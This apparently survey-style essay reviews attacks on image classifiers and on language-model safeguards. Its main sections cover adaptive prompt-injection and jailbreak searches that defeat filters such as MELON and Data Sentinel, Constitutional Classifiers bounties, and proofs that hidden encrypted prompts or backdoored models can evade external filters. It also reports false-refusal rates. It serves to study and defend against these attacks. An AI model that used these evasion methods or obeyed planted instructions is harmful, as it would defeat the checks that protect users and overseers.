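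The inventors' recurring mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, often with small modifications, and treat its failure as evidence of security. The attacks by Tramèr and colleagues were usually simpler than the inventors' own. Twelve of the thirteen groups of inventors replied and confirmed the results. Tramèr and colleagues didn't conclude that all the ideas were worthless. The last defence in the table retained some protection, but mixing images added almost nothing to it, because the underlying network had an accuracy of 42.5 percent on its own.

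Weak testing is still a problem. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) compared attack implementations and warned against relying on ready-made attack code without checking it, especially where safety or regulation depends on the result.

### Adversarial training

Of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues examined in 2018, the two that held up were both forms of adversarial training. The stronger came from Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They trained a network to minimise its loss on the worst images an attacker could produce:

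min over weights of the average over images of [max over changes within ε of L]

For each batch of training images, the developer runs PGD against the current network, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. For the next batch, the developer computes new attacks against the adjusted network, so the network can't improve just by learning to recognise one fixed set of attacks.

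Athalye and colleagues could not reduce this network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 below 47 percent with changes of up to 0.031, and they found no sign of a hidden gradient. The protection depends on how strong the attack used in training is. When developers combined adversarial training with thermometer encoding, they trained against an attack that the encoding had weakened. Under an attack that the encoding did not weaken, the combination kept 30 percent accuracy, less than adversarial training achieved alone.

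Later models have done better. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests them with AutoAttack, an automated set of attacks. A 2019 model keeps 59.5 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each colour value can change by up to 8/255. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness* gives 71.1 percent for a 2023 model, the best of the only three whose figures it reproduces. That model still misclassifies about 29 in 100 images under attack, and an attacker who can choose the image needs only one of those.

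Adversarial training also makes a network less accurate on unaltered images. According to a copy of the leaderboard on Carlini's website, the 2019 model labels 89.7 percent of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. An undefended network gets about 95 percent, so the defence roughly doubles the number of errors. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, several older models on RobustBench score about 57 to 62 percent on unaltered images and 28 to 29 percent under attack. Training also takes longer, because ten steps of PGD require eleven gradient computations per batch instead of one.

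### Randomised smoothing

Adversarial training comes without a proof, so a better attack could still lower these figures. Randomised smoothing provides a guarantee against all attacks within a stated distance, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. The system adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label:

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability that f(x + noise) = c

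Here f is the original classifier, and the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If an attacker moves the image a short distance, the new cloud of noisy copies overlaps heavily with the old one, so the vote can't change very much. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved exactly how far the image can move before the winning label might change. If the winning label gets a share p of the vote, and p is more than half, the label is safe within a Euclidean distance of at least

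R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and 84 percent of the vote, R is about 0.5. With 99 percent, it is about 1.16. More noise can extend the guarantee, but it also makes the copies harder to classify, which lowers p. In practice the system estimates p from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with a high chosen probability rather than with certainty.

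On ImageNet, a much harder collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee correct labels for 49 percent of images against any change shorter than 0.5. An attacker who spread a change of that length evenly across the 150,528 colour values of a 224 × 224 pixel image could alter each by only about a third of one brightness level out of 255. The attacker could also change a single colour value by half its range. According to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), researchers have extended the method to other shapes of permitted change, but have also proved negative results about it.

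### A narrow kind of attack

These successes apply only to attackers who obey the limit. Athalye and colleagues note that training a network on attacks limited by the largest change to any pixel gives only limited protection against attacks limited by a different measure of distance. The training also doesn't specifically prepare the network for a sticker on a road sign or a photograph from an unusual angle.

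The limit makes research possible because it lets two groups agree on whether an attack has succeeded. Real attackers seldom have a reason to stay within it. Spammers' misspellings, for example, are easy to notice. To train a filter against the worst permitted message, a mail provider would first have to define which rewordings still sell the product, and no simple measure of the distance between messages can do that.

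The evidence also comes almost entirely from laboratories. Tramèr and colleagues didn't believe that any system in use relied on the defences they broke. Their results show that inventors overestimated those defences, but not how often criminals attack image classifiers or how much damage the attacks do.

### AI systems as attackers

Tramèr and colleagues argued that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each defence required its own analysis. AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks, had been tried on four of the thirteen defences they studied. On two of those four, it succeeded only partly, while their own attacks succeeded completely. An AI agent might do better than AutoAttack, because it can read a defence's code and write an attack for it.

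Carlini, Rando and colleagues built *AutoAdvExBench* to measure this. From 612,495 papers, they found 46 whose defences were different enough from each other and whose code they could still run. These gave 51 implementations, and they added 24 tidy versions from a teaching course. An agent received the code and 1,000 images, and succeeded if it cut the classifier's accuracy to less than half its normal level.

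General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences, so Carlini and colleagues designed an agent that worked through the attack in stages. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, it got this far on the 51 research implementations:

| Stage | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defended classifier on an image | 31 |
| Compute a gradient through the whole defence | 22 |
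| Make a one-step attack work | 13 |
| Make a full PGD attack work | 11 |

The agent broke 21 percent of the defences. Old code was a major obstacle, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library. When a gradient existed but pointed in a useless direction, the agent never found the right fix, although Athalye and colleagues had published several in 2018. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75 percent of the teaching versions but only 13 percent of the research implementations, so much of the difficulty came from untidy code rather than from the defences themselves. Attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so even a low success rate is useful to someone with many targets.

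A later version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports that Claude Opus 4 broke 30 percent of the research implementations and 79 percent of the teaching versions. The strongest combination of agents broke 37 and 87 percent. These models date from 2025 and newer ones write much better code, so the figures probably understate what agents can do now.

Agents can also improve the attack algorithms. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents repeatedly proposed an algorithm, tested it and built on the results without human help. Their algorithms outperformed more than 30 existing white-box methods, though the targets were language models rather than image classifiers. Attacks on language models were harder to automate. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) had found that expert humans still outperformed automated attacks on them, whereas simple algorithms such as PGD were far better than people at beating image defences.

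## How well do safeguards around language models resist adaptive attacks?

The gradient attacks that beat image classifiers are much less reliable on text. An attacker has to replace whole tokens instead of changing pixels slightly, and a minor change in wording can alter a language model's output greatly and unpredictably. Many safeguards around language models looked strong partly because their developers had tested them only against fixed lists of attacks or weak ready-made ones.

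Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve language model safeguards with methods adapted to each one in *The Attacker Moves Second* (released in October 2025 and published at USENIX Security in 2026). For most of the safeguards, the developers had reported attack success rates near zero. The adapted attacks got past all twelve and succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them.

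### Four kinds of safeguard

Three of the twelve safeguards were protective prompts, which are extra text telling the model how to treat what it reads. Spotlighting uses markers to separate the user's request from outside material. Prompt sandwiching repeats the request after the outside material, so that the model is less likely to lose track of it. RPO uses an automated search to find wording that makes the model refuse harmful requests.

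Three more defenses train the model on known attacks. Circuit Breakers targets jailbreaks, while StruQ and MetaSecAlign target prompt injection. The training examples come partly from hand-written rules and partly from automated searches. Adversarial training of image classifiers, by contrast, computes new attacks against the current network at every training step.

Another four safeguards were filters, separate models that read the input or output and block whatever looks malicious. PromptGuard, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector are small language models trained on ordinary text and known attacks. Google sells the fourth, Model Armor, and keeps its design private.

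The last two defenses relied on a secret. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the suspect text. If the model fails to repeat the word, the text has probably taken control, and the system flags the text. MELON runs an AI agent twice, the second time with a harmless request for a summary in place of the user's request. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the instruction to take it probably came from the material the agent was reading. An attacker who doesn't know about the second run has no reason to prepare for it.

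### The attack loop

Nasr and colleagues describe all their attacks as versions of one loop:

1. Propose one or more candidate texts.
2. Score each candidate by how close it brings the protected system to the attacker's goal.
3. Select the most promising candidates.
4. Update the candidates, or the method of producing them, and start again.

Lowd and Meek searched for innocent words to add to spam in much the same way. The four forms of the loop differ mainly in who or what proposes the next candidate.

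The gradient form calculates which replacement tokens would make the forbidden output more likely. It needs access to the model's internals, and Nasr and colleagues used it only against RPO. In the reinforcement-learning form, a second language model writes a candidate, receives the response and its score, and writes another, five times per session. After a batch of sessions, a training step adjusts the attacking model's weights to make candidates like the high-scoring ones more likely. Against Data Sentinel, this attacker made almost no progress at first, then improved quickly after finding a few partly successful examples.

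The search-based attack keeps a pool of candidates and uses a language model to rewrite some of them. Another model reads the target's response and grades the attempt from 1 to 10. Like a classifier's confidence score, the grade separates near misses from attempts that were not close.

In the human form, people do all four steps themselves. More than 500 people took part in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it processed their text.

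### What the attacks achieved

The search attack ran on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks for AI agents. In each scenario, a user asks for something ordinary, and planted text is meant to make the agent do something else. Each cell below gives the share of scenarios in which one standard planted text worked, followed by the share in which the search succeeded within 800 attempts.

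| Added safeguard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | MetaSecAlign (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 5% → 96% |
| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 1% → 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% | 4% → 99% |
| Protect AI | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% | 6% → 94% |
| PromptGuard | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% | 4% → 95% |
| Model Armor | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% | 4% → 82% |
| PIGuard | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 0% → 64% |
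| MELON | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% | 0% → 84% |

Nasr and colleagues summarize the results for the two protective prompts by saying that attack success rose from as low as 1 percent in static tests to above 95 percent under adaptive attack. Their table shows that the static rate depends on the model. The 1 percent matches the result for Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, a model already trained against prompt injection. On Gemini, the standard attack text still worked in 28 percent of scenarios with Spotlighting in place, so the prompt gave little protection there even in the static test. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a static rate of 2 percent, and the adaptive search raised it to 96 percent.

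The weakness of static tests is clearest on GPT-5 Mini. The standard text never worked on it, with or without a safeguard, so a static test can't distinguish between these safeguards on that model. Under the search, attack success rates ranged from 47 to 81 percent. Spotlighting seems to have helped here, since the rate without it was 75 percent, but results varied a lot between runs. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would defeat GPT-5 Mini too.

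PIGuard was the hardest filter to get past, but no filter interfered more with ordinary work. Gemini completed 74 percent of its legitimate tasks without a safeguard and 39 percent with PIGuard. Protect AI's detector reduced task completion by the same amount and stopped far fewer attacks. The attack texts that succeeded often read like routine office notes, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block many real notes.

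MELON was easier to beat when the attacker knew how it worked, which is the situation Kerckhoffs warned about. On another model, Llama 3.3, the search succeeded in 76 percent of scenarios without any information about MELON. With a full description of MELON, it succeeded in 95 percent, because it quickly found texts that took effect only in the first run.

The remaining four safeguards were tested in other ways. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded on 98 percent of harmful requests against RPO, on all of them against Circuit Breakers, and in every case tried against StruQ. Against Data Sentinel, it made the model perform a task other than the one assigned with over 80 percent accuracy, about the same as on an unprotected model.

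### People against the search

Nasr and colleagues compared an automated search with a human competition on 29 combinations of scenario, safeguard and model. The search succeeded on 69 percent of them within 800 attempts, while at least one person succeeded on every one. This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the search had a single run. Three people attempted all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded on 75 percent, and the other two did worse than the search.

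Most human submissions failed, and only 0.2 to 0.3 percent succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with prompt sandwiching. But even at a 0.2 percent success rate, 500 independent submissions would have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one success.

### How far the results reach

Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker ample computing power because they wanted to know whether each safeguard could be beaten, regardless of how much computing that took. They argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day. Many of the attacks needed far less. When the search succeeded, the median number of attempts ranged across safeguards from 13 to 46 for Gemini and from 38 to 110 for GPT-5 Mini.

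The search also used information that a real attacker might lack. In the tests of filters, this included the filter's confidence score as well as its decision. Someone who plants text in a stranger's inbox usually can't see how the stranger's agent responds, though they may be able to practise on their own copy of the same product.

Most of the tests covered one safeguard at a time, whereas a careful company would use several together. The last column of the table comes closest to a layered test, with filters and other safeguards protecting a model already trained to resist injection. The search still succeeded in at least 64 percent of scenarios. But none of these combinations included account bans or staff who investigate suspicious activity.

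### The effect of a second attempt

An attacker using a simple search can do much better than a static test suggests. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) tested the same safeguards against one fixed prompt per harmful request and against a language model that could make ten attempts. The tests used 300 harmful requests and two small open-weight models. One safeguard, the self-reminder, is a note after the user's message that restates the model's safety obligations. Another, the layered version, combines the self-reminder with Spotlighting and has the model review its own answer in a separate context before releasing it.

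| Safeguard | Qwen2.5-7B, fixed prompt | Qwen2.5-7B, ten attempts | Llama-3.1-8B, fixed prompt | Llama-3.1-8B, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Layered | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

Spotlighting and the self-reminder looked equally good on Llama when tested with fixed prompts, but after ten attempts Spotlighting had let through nearly twice as many harmful requests as the self-reminder. Someone relying only on the fixed-prompt results could easily have chosen the weaker safeguard.

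Most of the increase in successful attacks on Qwen came from repeated attempts. In a sample of 100 requests, an attacker who never saw the model's replies beat the layered safeguard on 41, compared with 48 for one who read them and 11 for the fixed prompts. Hiding the reasons for a refusal would therefore have helped little. If attempts were independent, a 9.7 percent chance of success on each would give 64 percent after ten. The observed rate was 45 percent, probably because some requests are much harder than others.

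Adding a review of the answer to a protective prompt gave more protection than adding a second protective prompt. The two prompts tended to fail on the same requests, since both depend on the model continuing to obey an instruction while it reads the attacker's text. The review does not include that text. But combining the prompt with a review also raised false refusals on 250 harmless questions worded to look dangerous, from 9.6 to 19.6 percent on Qwen and from 8.0 to 25.6 percent on Llama. Ordinary users would see much lower rates, because they ask few questions like these.

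The gap between results against static and adaptive attacks also appears in larger commercial models. *aiXamine* (2026) scored models from 0 to 100 on how well they resist fixed jailbreaks and PAIR, an attack in which a second language model revises its request after each reply.

| Model | Score on fixed jailbreaks | Score on PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5 | 99.5 | 96 |
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 75 |
| Grok 4.1 | 99.1 | 38 |
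| Gemini 3 | 94.9 | 20 |

Grok did slightly better than GPT-5 on fixed jailbreaks but far worse under PAIR, an adaptive attack. Scores barely dropped for Claude-4.5 and for Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model that scored 99 under PAIR. Large drops are therefore common but not inevitable, at least against PAIR, which is several years old and familiar to developers.

Researchers still often test new safeguards against familiar attacks. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a filter that examines the probabilities a model assigns to the first token of its answer. The paper's main test of resistance to jailbreaks used five existing attacks, with 50 to 104 prompts each. The image defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had passed similar tests, so this test may not show how well the filter would resist an attack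 designed to defeat it.

### Constitutional Classifiers

The best evidence that added safeguards can hold up for a long time comes from Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two filters trained on examples that a language model generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. One filter checks the user's request, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. Anthropic used them mainly against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

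In 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of the system for seven days and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works across many forbidden requests. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 conversations. Four participants obtained harmful answers to all eight target questions, but only one used a fully universal jailbreak.

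This protection increased computation by 23 percent and refused 0.38 percent of live traffic, or about one request in 260. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), describes how they reduced both figures. Their main change to the filtering was to judge each answer together with the question, because an answer can look harmless on its own.

To save computing, the system first checks each exchange with a probe, which takes a weighted sum of internal signals that the protected model already computes as it writes. When the sum is high, a larger classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. In a month of live traffic, only about 5.5 percent of exchanges went to the larger classifier.

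The table compares four versions. A high-risk weakness is an attack that got answers to more than five of the eight target questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| Version | High-risk weaknesses found | Live traffic refused | Computing cost (earlier version = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version, separate filters | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% | 100 |
| Question and answer judged together | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
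| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Hired testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last version and found no universal jailbreak. The reduction in computing is large and easy to verify. If the earlier version added 23 percent to computing, as Anthropic first reported, the new one adds less than 1 percent. The refusal rate was 0.05 percent, or one request in 2,000. Some of the refused requests were presumably harmful, so the false positive rate is lower.

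The improvement in security is less certain because the numbers are small. At the earlier version's rate, 198,000 queries would turn up 3.7 high-risk weaknesses on average, but about 12 percent of the time they would turn up one or none by chance. The bounty rules and questions also differed for some versions. The testers found no universal jailbreak, but one may still have existed. They also missed one in the third version in the table, which experts outside the bounty programme found with considerable effort and automated tools.

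A stronger attack came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models. Davies and colleagues built an automated attack that found universal jailbreaks for the classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 in November 2025. It used about 660,000 queries and cost $330, not counting months of research, and it ran from accounts that were exempt from bans. A normal customer who tried this would send most of the queries to a system that could count how often it had flagged that customer. If Anthropic closed an account after every hundred queries, for example, the attacker would need 6,600 accounts. Davies and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring patterns across many requests as well as checking each one.

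The classifiers probably succeed largely because their subject is narrow. Few people have an innocent reason to ask for detailed instructions for a biological weapon, so a filter can be strict without affecting many legitimate users. Prompt injection is harder to filter because a planted instruction to send an email can look exactly like a legitimate one.

Jailbreaks can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a test of difficult science questions, on which it normally scored 74 percent. Under two jailbreaks that had worked against the older filters, it scored 32 and 49 percent. An attacker who gets past a filter in this way may receive bad advice, though the 17-point difference between the two scores suggests better jailbreaks could preserve more of the model's ability.

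### How long experts need

AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* measures safeguards by how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's testers found one for every system they examined, and the jailbroken models answered about as accurately as similar models without safeguards.

However, the time needed to get past safeguards rose sharply between two leading systems released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes to get past the first system's protection against biological misuse, using a weakness that was already public. For the second system, an expert took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and had to develop a new jailbreak. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer. The comparison covers only two systems, so it shows what a well-funded defence achieved rather than an average trend.

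Protection varied greatly even within a single model. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Developers often build extra filters for one subject, and these don't block harmful requests on other subjects.

More capable models weren't reliably safer. In data from a public competition, general ability accounted for less than 10 percent of the variation in resistance to attack. AISI attributes improvements in resistance to the effort companies put into building and testing safeguards.

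### A price for each model

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a July 2026 test from the research group FAR.AI, expressed the difference between models in dollars. The researchers combined 67 known jailbreak techniques at random into 1,000 attacks, and experts assembled another 500 combinations by hand. An attack counted as universal if it worked on more than 75 percent of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, which covered weapons of mass destruction, explosives and computer attacks.

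| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

Newer models weren't always more resistant to attacks. Grok 4.5 resisted the biological attacks that had worked on Grok 4.3, but it was at least as vulnerable as Grok 4.3 in the other areas.

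This was a large static test. Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that change in response to the target, so the zeros show resistance to combinations of known tricks but provide little evidence about adaptive adversaries. Other evidence on Fable 5 is less reassuring. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) reported a jailbreak in June, a month before the FAR.AI test, though such a jailbreak need not be universal or concern weapons. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, which covered 7,826 harmful requests, found that both models blocked nearly all attempts to disguise a request by fixed methods, and that most of the attacks that still succeeded were adaptive.

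### Breakable and expensive

A safeguard can have a working attack that takes a lot of work to find. Similarly, a thief with enough time will find the setting that opens a combination lock with a million settings, but probably not in ten minutes.

In FAR.AI's tests, about one random attack in 16 was universal against Grok 4.5 and one in 56 against Gemini 3.1 Pro, so an attacker who kept trying would soon find one. None of the 1,000 attacks worked against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but if the true rate were 0.3 percent, or one in 333, a run of 1,000 failures would still happen about one time in 20. The results are therefore consistent with every model having a jailbreak, though they also show that attackers have to search much longer for one on some models. For this reason, FAR.AI gives a minimum cost for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and doesn't call them secure.

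Making attacks take more work protects against some attackers more than others. Seven hours of expert work will discourage someone who is curious or acting on impulse, and it may be beyond a person without the skill, but it would be little burden to a government or a well-funded group.

Each attacker also needs less effort if people share what they find. One expert can spend seven hours on a universal jailbreak and post it online, and thousands of others can then use it in minutes. The company can respond by blocking the published text, so Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public jailbreaks to work poorly. They rewrote the techniques instead, and the rewritten versions often worked against two of the four models. Blocking particular wording therefore gives less protection than blocking the underlying technique.

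An attacker who can't break Fable 5 can also try Grok 4.5 for $58, if Grok is capable enough for the purpose. This limits how much one company's investment can reduce misuse overall. Open-weight models make the problem worse. Davies found them about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Users can also remove the trained refusals or switch off the filters on their own computers, and the developer can't patch a copy that someone has already downloaded.

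AISI still sees value in delaying misuse. The cost of building a model with a given ability has tended to fall quickly, so dangerous abilities that only a few well-protected models have today will probably spread to less protected ones. Strong safeguards on the leading models can give governments and companies time to prepare, for example by using those same models to find and fix software weaknesses before attackers exploit them.

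## Can a filter outside the model ever catch everything?

AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they examined, but better filters might have stopped those jailbreaks. Two theoretical papers argue that no filter that sees only the model's input and output text could stop every attack.

### Answers in code

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of rule a filter can enforce. A syntactic rule, such as a ban on a list of slurs, concerns the text itself, and a computer can check it exactly. A semantic rule, such as a ban on instructions for committing a crime, concerns what the text means. Filters around language models mostly try to enforce semantic rules.

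When the text is a computer program, its meaning is what the program does. Rice's theorem, from 1953, states that no algorithm can tell, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property that some programs have and others lack. No filter can therefore recognise every harmful program a model might write. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem assumes unlimited memory and so doesn't strictly apply to real computers, but they point out that antivirus software has the same problem in practice.

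The main argument also covers short texts. Suppose a user asks the model to write its answer in a code that the user can reverse. The coded answer is as useful to them as the plain one, so a filter that blocks the plain answer should block the coded one too. But any harmless answer could stand for a forbidden one in some code. A filter that checks only the answer, with no information about which codes the user can reverse, can't rule this out, so it must either block everything or risk missing something.

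Even a filter that allowed only the answers "yes" and "no" would leak information, because a user could ask for a forbidden text one bit at a time in separate conversations. A text of 2,000 characters, at eight bits each, would take 16,000 conversations, or more than five months at 100 a day. The model would also have to work from exactly the same text every time, which it may not do, because many models pick their words partly at random.

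The proof about coded answers applies only to filters that check the answer alone. A filter that also checks the request, as the newer Constitutional Classifiers do, may detect the instruction to use a code.

### Splitting a request into harmless parts

A filter that reads requests helps less when each request is harmless on its own. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to restore them. Most of its parts have ordinary uses. Backup software, for example, also encrypts files. A user could ask for the parts in separate conversations and then combine them, which Glukhov and colleagues call a mosaic prompt. They note that Isaac Asimov described a similar loophole in his fictional laws of robotics, where several robots each carry out an innocent-looking step of a poisoning.

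A filter that checks one conversation at a time can't detect a task split across several, however well it analyzes each part. But the user has to know which parts to ask for and how they fit together. In the extreme case, a model that types single letters on request can be used to write anything, but only by someone who already knows what to write. Mosaic prompts, which split a task in this way, are therefore more useful to a programmer who wants to save time than to someone who lacks the knowledge.

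Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat the problem as a computer security problem and use measures such as access controls and user monitoring. Monitoring could reveal that one account has requested most of the parts of a weapon, but an attacker can spread the requests over several accounts.

### A message the filter has no time to read

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) covers filters that check the user's prompt before the model sees it. Developers usually make such a filter much smaller than the model because it runs on every request. Ball, Gluch and colleagues proved that this difference in computing power can be enough to defeat the filter.

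The main theorem applies to any source of innocent prompts, as long as the prompts are varied. For each such source, there is a language model and a source of harmful prompts that work on it, and no filter running much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. Producing a harmful prompt takes about as long as producing an innocent one.

The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that the sender can create quickly but that nobody else can solve without a set amount of computation. The best-known version starts with a number r and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n each time:

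solution = r^(2^t) mod n

Here n is the product of two large prime numbers. Each squaring needs the result of the previous one, so more computers don't speed up the work. The sender knows the two primes and can use them to take a shortcut. For example, if r is 2 and n is 33, the first four squarings give 4, 16, 25 and 31. Someone who knows that 33 is 3 × 11 can calculate that a million squarings also give 31. Anyone could find the shortcut for a number this small, but cryptographers assume that nobody can find it without the primes when n has hundreds of digits.

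In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the solution to a puzzle as the key. Encrypted text looks random, and so do many of the wording choices in an ordinary prompt. The attacker uses the encrypted text to make those choices, so the resulting prompt looks innocent. The model in the proof recovers the encrypted text from the wording, solves the puzzle and follows the request.

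Suppose the model can spend 1,000 units of computing on a prompt and the filter can spend 10. The model can then solve a puzzle that takes 500 units, but the filter can't. If the developer raises the filter's budget to 600 units, the filter can solve that puzzle, but the attacker can switch to one that takes 900. The attack stops working only when the filter has about as much computing power as the model. Real filters, such as the latest Constitutional Classifiers, can have far less.

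Two more theorems cover filters with much more computing power, as long as their running time doesn't grow exponentially. Both theorems assume that the model holds a secret key that lets it read the attacker's messages. Their cryptographic assumptions are weaker, but the model has to cooperate with the attacker, as it might if someone had planted a backdoor during training.

Ball and colleagues also proved a theorem about filters that check the model's answers. It holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model, but it applies only where harm is hard to recognise. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain kinds of customer. The theorem is less relevant to instructions for making a bomb, which a filter can recognise if they are in plain language.

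### From the theorems to real systems

The main theorem shows only that a filter can fail for some model. The model in the proof searches the wording of its prompts for hidden puzzles, which ordinary models don't do, and Ball and colleagues concede that its behaviour may be "contrived". But they argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. In 2016, for example, attackers stole more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain through a flaw that specialists had regarded as theoretical.

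An attack similar to the one in the theorem has already worked on commercial assistants. *Zero-click Grok data theft* (August 2026), a report by the security company Adversa AI, describes encrypted instructions that text filters couldn't read but that Grok and Gemini decrypted by running code. The attack still worked on Grok on 19 August. Its success rate on Gemini had fallen sharply since June, though Adversa AI couldn't tell whether Google had changed the filters, the model or both.

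That case also differs from the theorem in that decrypting the instructions took little computing. A small filter could have read them if it had been able to run code, and a developer could add that ability without making the filter as large as the model.

The theorems also don't show how much work it takes to find a bypass for an existing model. Every model could have a bypass, but finding it could take far more work on some models than on others, as in FAR.AI's tests.

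The theorems also don't guarantee that a real model will give a useful answer. The model in the proof decodes the request perfectly and answers it as usual. A real model may make mistakes when decoding the request or encoding its answer, and two jailbreaks of Claude Opus 4 greatly lowered its score on a science test.

### Stronger and better-informed filters

One reply is to use a filter as capable as the model. This removes the difference in computing power that the main theorem relies on, but it roughly doubles the cost of each request if the filter reads and reasons as much as the model does. The developer also needs a reason to trust the filter. Ball and colleagues discuss a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and others to guard powerful AI agents with a "Scientist AI", a system that explains the world but pursues no goals of its own. They argue that if this system is trustworthy and as capable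 as the agent, its owner could use it instead of the agent.

That objection is strongest when the two systems can do the same job. A system that only judges plans may be easier to make safe than one that carries them out, and its owner may still need a person or another system to do that. Two equally capable systems can also have different weaknesses, in which case an attacker would have to fool both with the same text. The judge would still be vulnerable to adaptive attacks, and it might make many of the same mistakes if its developers trained it on similar data.

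A filter can also read the model's internal activity. The model has to decode a hidden request to follow it, so the decoded request must be present somewhere in its calculations. A small probe could then detect the request without decoding it again. The theorems don't rule this out, because they cover only filters without access to the model's internals. The version of the Constitutional Classifiers that needs the least compute already uses such a probe as its first check.

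Glukhov and colleagues didn't study filters of this kind, but they doubted that anyone could guarantee their reliability. A probe learns from examples, and a new attack may produce internal signals unlike any in those examples. The decoding may also happen in a separate program that the model calls, where the probe can't detect it. The program then returns the decoded text to the model, and the developer can have a filter check that text before the model acts on it.

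The developer could instead refuse any input the filter can't read. This would stop the crudest attacks, but programmers often have good reasons to give an assistant compressed files, encrypted text or long strings of random characters. Adversa AI therefore recommends reviewing unreadable text that comes with decryption instructions, rather than blocking it automatically. Refusal also wouldn't stop the attack in the theorem, since those prompts look like ordinary language.

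A filter might destroy a hidden message by rewording every prompt. Ball and colleagues prove that if a watermark can survive a certain kind of rewording, so can a harmful message. A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's text that shows where the text came from. The developer could remove all room for hidden messages by accepting only prompts from a fixed list, but then users could no longer ask their own questions.

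### Removing dangerous knowledge

An attacker who hides a request from a filter gains nothing if the model doesn't know enough to answer it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested in *Deep Ignorance* whether developers could keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing it from the training data. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without material related to biological weapons.

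The researchers used a list of suspicious terms to flag about 8 percent of the documents. In the stricter version, they removed all of these, while in a milder version, a small language model reviewed some of them and put the harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training. This filter also makes mistakes, but an attacker can't keep rewording a request until it passes, because the filtering is over before the model exists.

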